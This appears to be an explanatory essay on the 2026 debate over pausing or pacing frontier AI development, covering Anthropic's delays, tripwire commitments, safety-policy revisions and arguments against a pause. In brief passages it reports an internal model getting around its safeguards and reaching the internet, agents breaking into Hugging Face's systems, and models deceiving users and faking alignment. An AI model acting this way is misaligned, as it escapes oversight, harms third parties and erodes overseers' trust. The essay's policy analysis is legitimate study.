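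Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. The current wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require.

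### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate the effect of these measures using a computer model of "takeoff", the period in which AI takes over more and more of the work of AI research. The forecasters compare when AI reaches some milestone with and without a given delay. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the results vary widely, and the group reports the median. On this basis, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

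The estimate is small because the delay affects only pretraining, and Lifland assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A model that starts training in January can presumably use what the researchers have discovered since November, so the company recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about how far the delay sets Anthropic back, but that is a poor guide to how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. He did not justify the delay mainly as a way to postpone them, though. If the extra work on security and alignment succeeds, the next model will be safer even if it is hardly any later, and a forecast of dates doesn't measure that benefit.

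Waiting periods do better because they apply again to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same AI Futures model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
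| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
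| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Even these delays are modest, because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals, as they stand, would not gain the year or two he hoped for.

The figures agree partly because they come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also depend on how fast AI would advance without any delay. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI research to be fully automated in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down, and a different forecast would give different delays. Lifland's figures for the longer wait are also generous, because they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

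None of these estimates covers the fifth principle, which might slow development much more, depending on where the government set the thresholds. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can spend on AI research. He expects constant disputes if officials have to judge whether a model is safe enough, because the science of assessing such risks is still poor. He nevertheless wants the government to have the power to block models, since he trusts the companies' judgement even less.

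### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting an industry design its own limits. In his view, the September proposals all benefited Anthropic, which could also revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers they worked beside, many would apply for jobs at the company they were checking. Karpf thinks their relationship with the company would probably resemble Arthur Andersen's with Enron, which it audited.

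Amodei's November essay addresses part of this. He proposes making evaluators compulsory and letting the government stop a training run. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages on state law and liability with approval. Amodei's measures would give evaluators the legal backing Karpf said they lacked. They would not solve the problem of pay, although a law could make evaluators wait some years before joining a company they had assessed.

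Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity decide how fast to develop frontier AI, instead of companies and national governments. The industry would find it harder to capture such an assembly. But governments would still have to carry out its decisions, and it's not obvious why those racing to develop AI would agree to do so.

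On 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that they only wanted regulations that suited them, or were trying to influence the election.

The companies answer that they face a prisoner's dilemma, which is reasonable up to a point. A company with a three-month lead could delay for six weeks and stay ahead, but not for a year. Both companies have already done something alone. Besides Anthropic's measures, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Investors don't always punish restraint, either. AI stocks fell after the September endorsements, but Anthropic's shares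 rose by about 7% on the morning it announced its delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading doesn't prove much, but Sacks has a point that the companies could do more without waiting for Congress.

### Is it legal for competitors to slow down together?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back what they offer customers. On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

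Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argue that safety talks can be organised in other ways. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* in November also opposed a formal exemption, but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

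Posts praising an essay seem to be weak evidence of a conspiracy, especially since nobody who posted said how much anyone would slow down. A private agreement on how long to wait between models would be more serious. That risk gives the companies another reason to want a law. If Congress set the waiting period, they would be obeying a statute and wouldn't need to make a deal with their rivals.

### Is slowing down enough?

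People who want a halt think pacing leaves the main danger in place. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he took Amodei to be suggesting 50 km/h, but when he read about the 14-day wait, he decided 85 was closer. He advises stopping the car. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

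Lifland would also pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years.

Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he does not want to give up its benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this confidence in safety without really arguing for it.

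Amodei argues that researchers learn from each model, so extra time helps them anticipate problems further ahead. Häggström's comparison is unfair in this respect, because a driver in fog learns nothing about the canyon by going slower. Amodei's argument holds if the failures of today's models resemble those of much more capable ones. If the worst failures appear only in systems that can already resist correction, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, slower development mostly postpones the disaster.

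Amodei wants to slow development by a year or two, but he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A slowdown by the democracies alone would therefore usually be shorter than he thinks is needed. To get the rest, they would have to extend their lead or persuade China to slow down too.

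## The case for preparing now and stopping only on agreed evidence

Others think a pause is not yet justified or possible, but would prepare for one now and commit to pausing if agreed evidence emerged. Anthropic took roughly this view in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Anthropic wanted developers to create a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. It also warned that if one company slowed down alone, less cautious ones could take the lead.

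Much of the appeal of this approach is political. People who think the danger is imminent and people who think it will never come can both promise to stop on agreed evidence, because the skeptics don't expect to have to stop.

### How an if-then commitment works

A developer or a government promises that certain safeguards must be in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, which Holden Karnofsky calls a tripwire. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even developing it, until they are. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on this idea in 2023 and has since joined Anthropic, explained it in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

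His main example is a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The tripwire might be a model that gives someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a better than 10% chance of success. Once a model crossed it, the developer could release that model only in a form that reliably withheld such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer who could not do both should not keep the model. In practice, this means pausing development at the first signs that a model is nearing the tripwire.

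Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would try to make real weapons with the model's help. Researchers can instead give people similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are much simpler, such as asking the model biology questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Testers can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly, or overestimate it because it has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, making the safeguards compulsory once tests suggest the tripwire is near.

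A usable commitment specifies a capability or behaviour, a test that detects it, the action to take, the people who decide, and the condition that ends the pause. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely includes an action but no test. In the weapons example, the pause ends when the safeguards work. An end condition is much harder to write for loss of control, because nobody knows which safeguards would be enough.

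Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested six capabilities that might deserve such commitments. He expected companies to experiment with voluntary promises for a year or two before outside auditors, and eventually regulators, took over.

### What companies have promised

Around the time of the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper shows that the three companies with detailed frameworks that year put this differently. OpenAI would not develop a model further if it still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. Anthropic would pause as needed to keep its safety commitments. Google DeepMind would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols",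 which left it a way to continue.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe", which two people can apply differently to the same test result.

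These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. Low scores are also natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so some of the vagueness was avoidable.

Companies have acted on their triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. It did not need to pause because the safeguards were ready. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threats in question did not warrant that protection.

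In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it removed this commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

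Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Otherwise the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a pause might matter most.

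### Red lines and crisis exercises

Some of the same ideas appear in proposals for international red lines, which are things governments would agree never to let AI do. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but left governments to choose the lines.

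Unlike a ban on a particular use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, a ban on self-improvement requires measuring how capable a model is, unless it also covers the AI tools that researchers already use every day.

Crisis exercises let people rehearse these decisions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI. They reported that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. These findings are the impressions of people who ran the exercise and don't show what real governments would do. A rehearsal can still expose practical problems, such as two agencies that each expect the other to give the order to stop.

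### A trigger for automated AI research

If AI takes over AI research, every other dangerous capability may arrive sooner. A law could include the following trigger, whose measure of progress comes from Anthropic's policy.

| Part | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Capability | AI doubles the rate at which a company's models improve |
| Test | An outside evaluator compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and estimates how much of the increase is due to AI |
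| Buffer | The company must act when the rate reaches 1.5 times the earlier one |
| Action | The company stops training more capable models and stops using its newest model to develop successors, while existing products stay available |
| Who decides | A regulator, within 30 days of the evaluator's report |
| End | The evaluator finds that people can monitor all the AI research, and that there is strong evidence the models have not acquired dangerous goals |

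Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples its computing power each year and also makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because they would still have to wait for training runs and for experiments that produce nothing useful.

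Events at Anthropic in 2026 show where such a trigger could fail.

**It is disputed whether the test has been met.** Anthropic said publicly in August that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by 15 July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". In November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

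Better statistics would not easily settle this. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. With a buffer at 1.5, the central estimates would all have been high enough to require action. But people would probably have had the same argument some months earlier about whether the rate had reached 1.5.

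Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date in METR's review. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady, even if AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument is sensible, and nothing suggests that the company was trying to escape its own rule. But a developer should still need someone else's consent to redefine a threshold it may be about to cross.

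Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing to investors on 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. One strength of the policy is that it lets Anthropic act on expectations, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously recognized such an acceleration only afterwards.

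But meeting the threshold did not in itself require a pause. Once it is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI check the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment more systematically, and publish its findings subject to outside review. It postponed its next model at the end of November, but the policy would have required this only in the two situations described above.

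**Much of the evidence stays inside the company.** METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

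Outsiders have good reason to want to check. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. A regulator could see the redacted material in confidence without helping competitors. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but that is better than trusting the company.

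*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company in that position has a strong reason to question an unwelcome test result. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) also criticised it by name for continuing. A trigger written into law would ease the pressure from rivals in the same country, but only if the government had the legal power to order a stop, and rivals elsewhere could still carry on.

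### Waiting too long and backing out

People who want a halt now object that triggers, or agreed evidence that would prompt a stop, make it respectable to continue AI development until it is too late. AI models have already deceived users and pretended to share their trainers' goals. Someone writing a trigger in 2020 might well have listed both as reasons to pause, yet development went on. If people get used to each new sign of danger, they will always expect the next model, rather than the current one, to meet the trigger.

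Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment paper that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that the approach is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risk is huge and imminent. He also warned in 2024 that the commitments might not be ready if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years.

Supporters can answer that politicians who will not agree to a halt today would otherwise let AI development continue with no agreed trigger for stopping it, and that having a trigger does not prevent anyone from stopping sooner. This seems right as long as stopping remains possible. If dangerous models come to need far less computing power, governments may lose the ability to stop development while they wait for the evidence.

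Others object that companies abandon their commitments as soon as they become hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including when other developers made no similar commitments, but some outsiders remember its employees telling them that the policy was binding.

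Karnofsky had expected something like this. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause releasing a company if a developer without such commitments was close to building more capable models. He never thought voluntary promises would stop companies from racing towards large profits. He saw them as prototypes for regulation, and in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) he argued for releasing imperfect versions early and improving them. On this view, Anthropic's retreat is a reason to write triggers into law.

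The law has only begun to do this. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because the developer writes the framework, the threat of a fine also gives it a reason to promise less.

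## The case against a pause

People who oppose a pause often disagree with one another about AI. Some expect it to become so powerful that the leading country will dominate the rest. Others expect it to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. Politicians and columnists often use both arguments at once, but the two are hard to reconcile, since a technology too ordinary to be dangerous is unlikely to decide the balance of power. Some objections apply only to one country stopping alone, while others apply to giving any government the power to order a stop.

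### If China carries on

*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could cause the US to lose it. If the lead is nine months and American companies stop for a year while Chinese companies continue at the same speed, the Chinese companies will be three months ahead when the Americans start again. If the Americans instead worked at half speed for that year, their lead would shrink to three months.

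President Trump thinks the lead is worth almost anything. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei takes the danger of AI seriously but also wants to keep the lead, because he thinks a Chinese lead would put the whole world in "grave danger". Even his modest proposals go too far for some, as the title *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) shows.

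Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country could lead in only some capabilities, and its lead could last a few months or many years. To turn better models into military dominance, it would also need factories, energy, engineers and allies. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became so powerful that none of these mattered. This is a good question for anyone who wants to win the race, because control matters more as the technology becomes more decisive.

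The argument also doesn't cover countries stopping together. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade. If inspectors could confirm that both sides had slowed, neither would fall behind. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, so such a deal isn't close, but that doesn't weaken the case for one.

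Most of this dispute is about facts: how large the lead is, what a lead is worth, and whether each country could check on the other. It is also partly about values, because someone who thinks a world dominated by Beijing would be nearly as bad as extinction will accept a much larger risk of extinction to avoid it. The strategic argument is strong against a long pause by one country but weak against a pause shorter than the lead.

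### What delay would cost

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI is going to save many lives, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any pause.

Amodei doesn't estimate how many deaths a pause would cause, but a rough calculation is simple. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, and a one-year pause would delay every step toward that point by a year, the pause would result in about 20 million additional deaths.

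About 8 billion people are alive today, so extinction would kill 400 times as many. On these figures, a one-year pause prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If the risk is 10%, the pause has to remove only a fortieth of it. But skilled forecasters who don't specialise in AI have put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at roughly 0.4%. If they are right, a one-year pause would have to remove more than 60% of the risk, which seems unlikely.

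The calculation makes several assumptions, and changing them can reverse the answer:

- **The pause delays every benefit by its full length.** New drugs also need clinical trials, factories and doctors, and some of that work could go on during a pause. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep using AI for drug discovery. Both points make the cost smaller.
- **All deaths count equally.** Many people who die of disease are old, while extinction would kill children as well. Counting lost years of life instead of lives would make a pause look better.
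- **Only people alive now count.** Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.
- **The pause reduces the risk at all.** If it let a less careful developer take the lead, it could increase the risk, and then there would be no benefit to set against the deaths.

A pause would also reduce economic growth. If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, a one-year delay would leave world output about 1% lower in each later year than it would otherwise have been. World output is now more than $100 trillion a year, so the loss would be more than $1 trillion annually.

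Supporters of a slowdown reply that the future they want would not be stagnant. Under the plan that Kokotajlo and his colleagues favour, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the economy would still roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would be in paid work. Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many opponents of the employees' July statement imagine "fast" progress that is no faster than what its signatories want. The signatories are trying to prevent something far faster. If he is right, the two sides disagree partly about what will happen if nobody intervenes, and they may want much the same speed.

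That leaves two disagreements. One is about how to weigh people who are ill now against people who might never be born. The other is about how much safer a year of delay would make AI, which nobody has reliably estimated.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known sceptical account of AI risk, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they think this will not take drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They also expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies first have to build products around each new ability, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators.

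If they are right, a pause would be harmful as well as unnecessary. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because the main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality. Restricting who may build AI would tend to leave fewer people in control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. In a May 2026 essay, they give the example of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find its flaws. For years, fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone, including criminals, can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they recommend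 screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

Events over the summer challenged this view. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and similar though mostly less serious incidents came to light at other companies. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills, above all hacking. They now think cyberattacks by AI agents need urgent action.

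They did not conclude that anyone should pause. They believe known methods of *control* would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Control means limiting what an AI agent can do, whatever its goals, whereas alignment means giving it the right goals. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, more research on control, and standards for how AI companies run themselves, which they call a key way to "pace the frontier". They also think the summer's events supported their *continuity hypothesis*, that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do great harm. The agents' conduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious damage and bad at covering their tracks.

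The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, disputes that people can contain advanced AI without also aligning it. It also objects to setting some risks aside as speculative or too distant to prepare for. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argues, in Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, that AI is abnormal because new dangers emerge that even its developers did not foresee.

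Their own essays give reason to doubt that resilience will be built, which may be a more serious problem. Resilience depends on many companies, agencies and hospitals all doing their part. In May they wrote that the American government is bad at organising such efforts, and in September they admitted having trusted the companies too much. If nobody builds the resilience, the alternative to a pause is continuing AI development without it. The continuity hypothesis also rests on evidence from agents that were easy to catch, and more capable ones may be better at hiding.

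Other sceptics argue more narrowly that estimates of extinction risk are really opinions, because humanity has never gone extinct and so nobody has a track record of predicting it. The two estimates I used to assess the harm from delay, 10% and 0.4%, differ by a factor of 25. That is a good reason not to base a law on any particular number, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, since the people who expect AI to be safe have no track record here either. Amodei adds that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, so anyone forecasting it has to make assumptions about the policies the forecast is supposed to inform.

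How dangerous AI will become is a factual question that no one can settle soon. People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan think it belongs to those who want to restrict AI, while ControlAI thinks it belongs to those who want to build it.

### New powers and old companies

A government could misuse the power to stop training runs. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens people who would not be responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. MIRI's draft agreement would do the first two. It would avoid the third if legislatures ratified it after a proper debate, but a president who ordered a shutdown without the legislature might do all three.

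Governments have overreacted to information technology before. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making on the internet. Congress later passed a version limited to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. In the same decade, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, sought a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

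American courts might strike down parts of a halt for similar reasons. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint, an order forbidding speech in advance, which courts rarely allow. It reaches much the same conclusion about limits on releasing models openly. Aaron Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft, so this objection doesn't come from an opponent of the proposal.

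Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the restrictions would keep growing, and ask proponents where they would stop. MIRI's draft gives exact limits, but these seem hard to keep fixed. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then after five years a developer could match a model that takes 10^24 operations today with about 4 × 10^21, too few to need permission under the draft. Officials would have to keep lowering the limits or suppress research that makes training more efficient, and the draft does the latter.

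A pause of a few months would be much less intrusive, because few companies can train frontier models and inspectors could watch their data centres without watching anyone else. So the objection is strongest against a halt lasting decades. How far monitoring powers would spread is partly a factual question, but people who agree on the answer can still disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety.

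Another political objection is that the largest companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down, and was preparing to sell shares while talking of a $30 trillion market. But he also thinks an unrestrained race will produce the worst possible outcomes, so he wants the public to set the rules. The objection is a reason to be careful about who writes a law, and it applies to some pauses more than others. Even MIRI's halt might help today's leading companies, because they could keep selling their existing models while the cap on training prevented newcomers from building better ones. But they would lose the future growth that investors are paying for, which is probably why none of them has asked for such a halt.

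Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks accused the two companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Europe is also moving toward product liability. From 9 December 2026, its rules treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability works well for ordinary harm because companies want to avoid paying for it. It works badly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns, and it cannot work for extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

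Some critics say the industry benefits from fear of AI. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that journalists and politicians who repeated dramatic claims about OpenAI's agents helped the industry shape how the public and policymakers see AI. Companies may well like having their products described as powerful, but they would not want a ban, and their motives don't show whether the danger is real.

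Legislatures have limited time, and others worry that talk of extinction leaves less of it for the harm AI already does. But Kapoor and Narayanan list several measures that they and people who fear superintelligence both support, such as audits, transparency rules and legal protection for outside safety researchers. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action on any of them. Since both sides want these measures, arguments about extinction can hardly be the main obstacle to them.

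### What happens when a pause ends

A pause might also backfire by causing AI to improve in a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose governments forbid companies to train new frontier models for two years, but companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the ban ends, companies can use all the new chips and methods at once. People who study AI call this unused potential an *overhang*.

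Anthropic puts normal progress at a ninefold gain each year from more chips and better methods. At that rate, the first new model after a two-year ban could benefit from an 81-fold gain all at once. Without the ban, companies would probably have built several models in between, and they would have learned something about each new model from the faults of the one before.

The evidence for the overhang argument is indirect. Lifland estimates that Anthropic will make up nearly all of its six-week delay, as the argument predicts, but that estimate comes from a forecasting model. Nobody has paused frontier AI development long enough to test the argument directly.

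Even a large jump would only bring AI to about where it would have been without the pause, and safety researchers would have had two more years to prepare. The overhang might also be smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because companies have little reason to buy expensive chips that they are not allowed to use. But people would lose the chance to learn from the models in between. Governments could restore some of that by ending a pause gradually, for instance by tripling the permitted amount of training every few months and testing the models at each step.

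Supporters of a pause could also prevent an overhang by restricting chips and research during the pause, as MIRI proposes, but these measures threaten civil liberties the most. A government therefore has to choose between a narrow pause, which lets companies accumulate chips and research to use when it ends, and a broad one, which requires much more control over what people may make and study. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions of any kind might fail suddenly if one discovery made powerful models cheap to train, and that a society that had relied on them instead of building up its defences would suffer more. The size of an overhang is a factual question, and supporters should want to answer it before they choose what to restrict.

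### What would change opponents' minds

Trump comes closest to opposing any pause. He regards the American lead as non-negotiable and says the dangers people fear "won't happen". To support a pause, he would presumably need to believe both that the danger was real and that winning the race would not protect the winner. Sacks doesn't object if companies stop voluntarily, but he opposes an approval process. Liability would not stop a dangerous project until it had hurt someone. Neither man has publicly named evidence that would make him support a compulsory pause.

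People who oppose a pause only because of China would have little left to object to if inspectors could show that Chinese companies had stopped too. To support a pause, Amodei would also have to lose his confidence that people can build AI safely, and he has not said what would cause that.

Kapoor and Narayanan come closer to offering a test of when they should change their view. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they want strong grounds for it, and even stronger grounds where a less restrictive remedy would work. So they ought to reconsider if AI agents began to hide dangerous behaviour well, or if defences kept failing even after governments had paid for them. The clearest evidence against the continuity hypothesis would be a disaster that no smaller incident had foreshadowed. That evidence would arrive with the harm, so anyone who relies on the hypothesis also has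 to rely on governments to act on the smaller incidents that come first.

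## Whether disasters lead to lasting controls: the record in other fields

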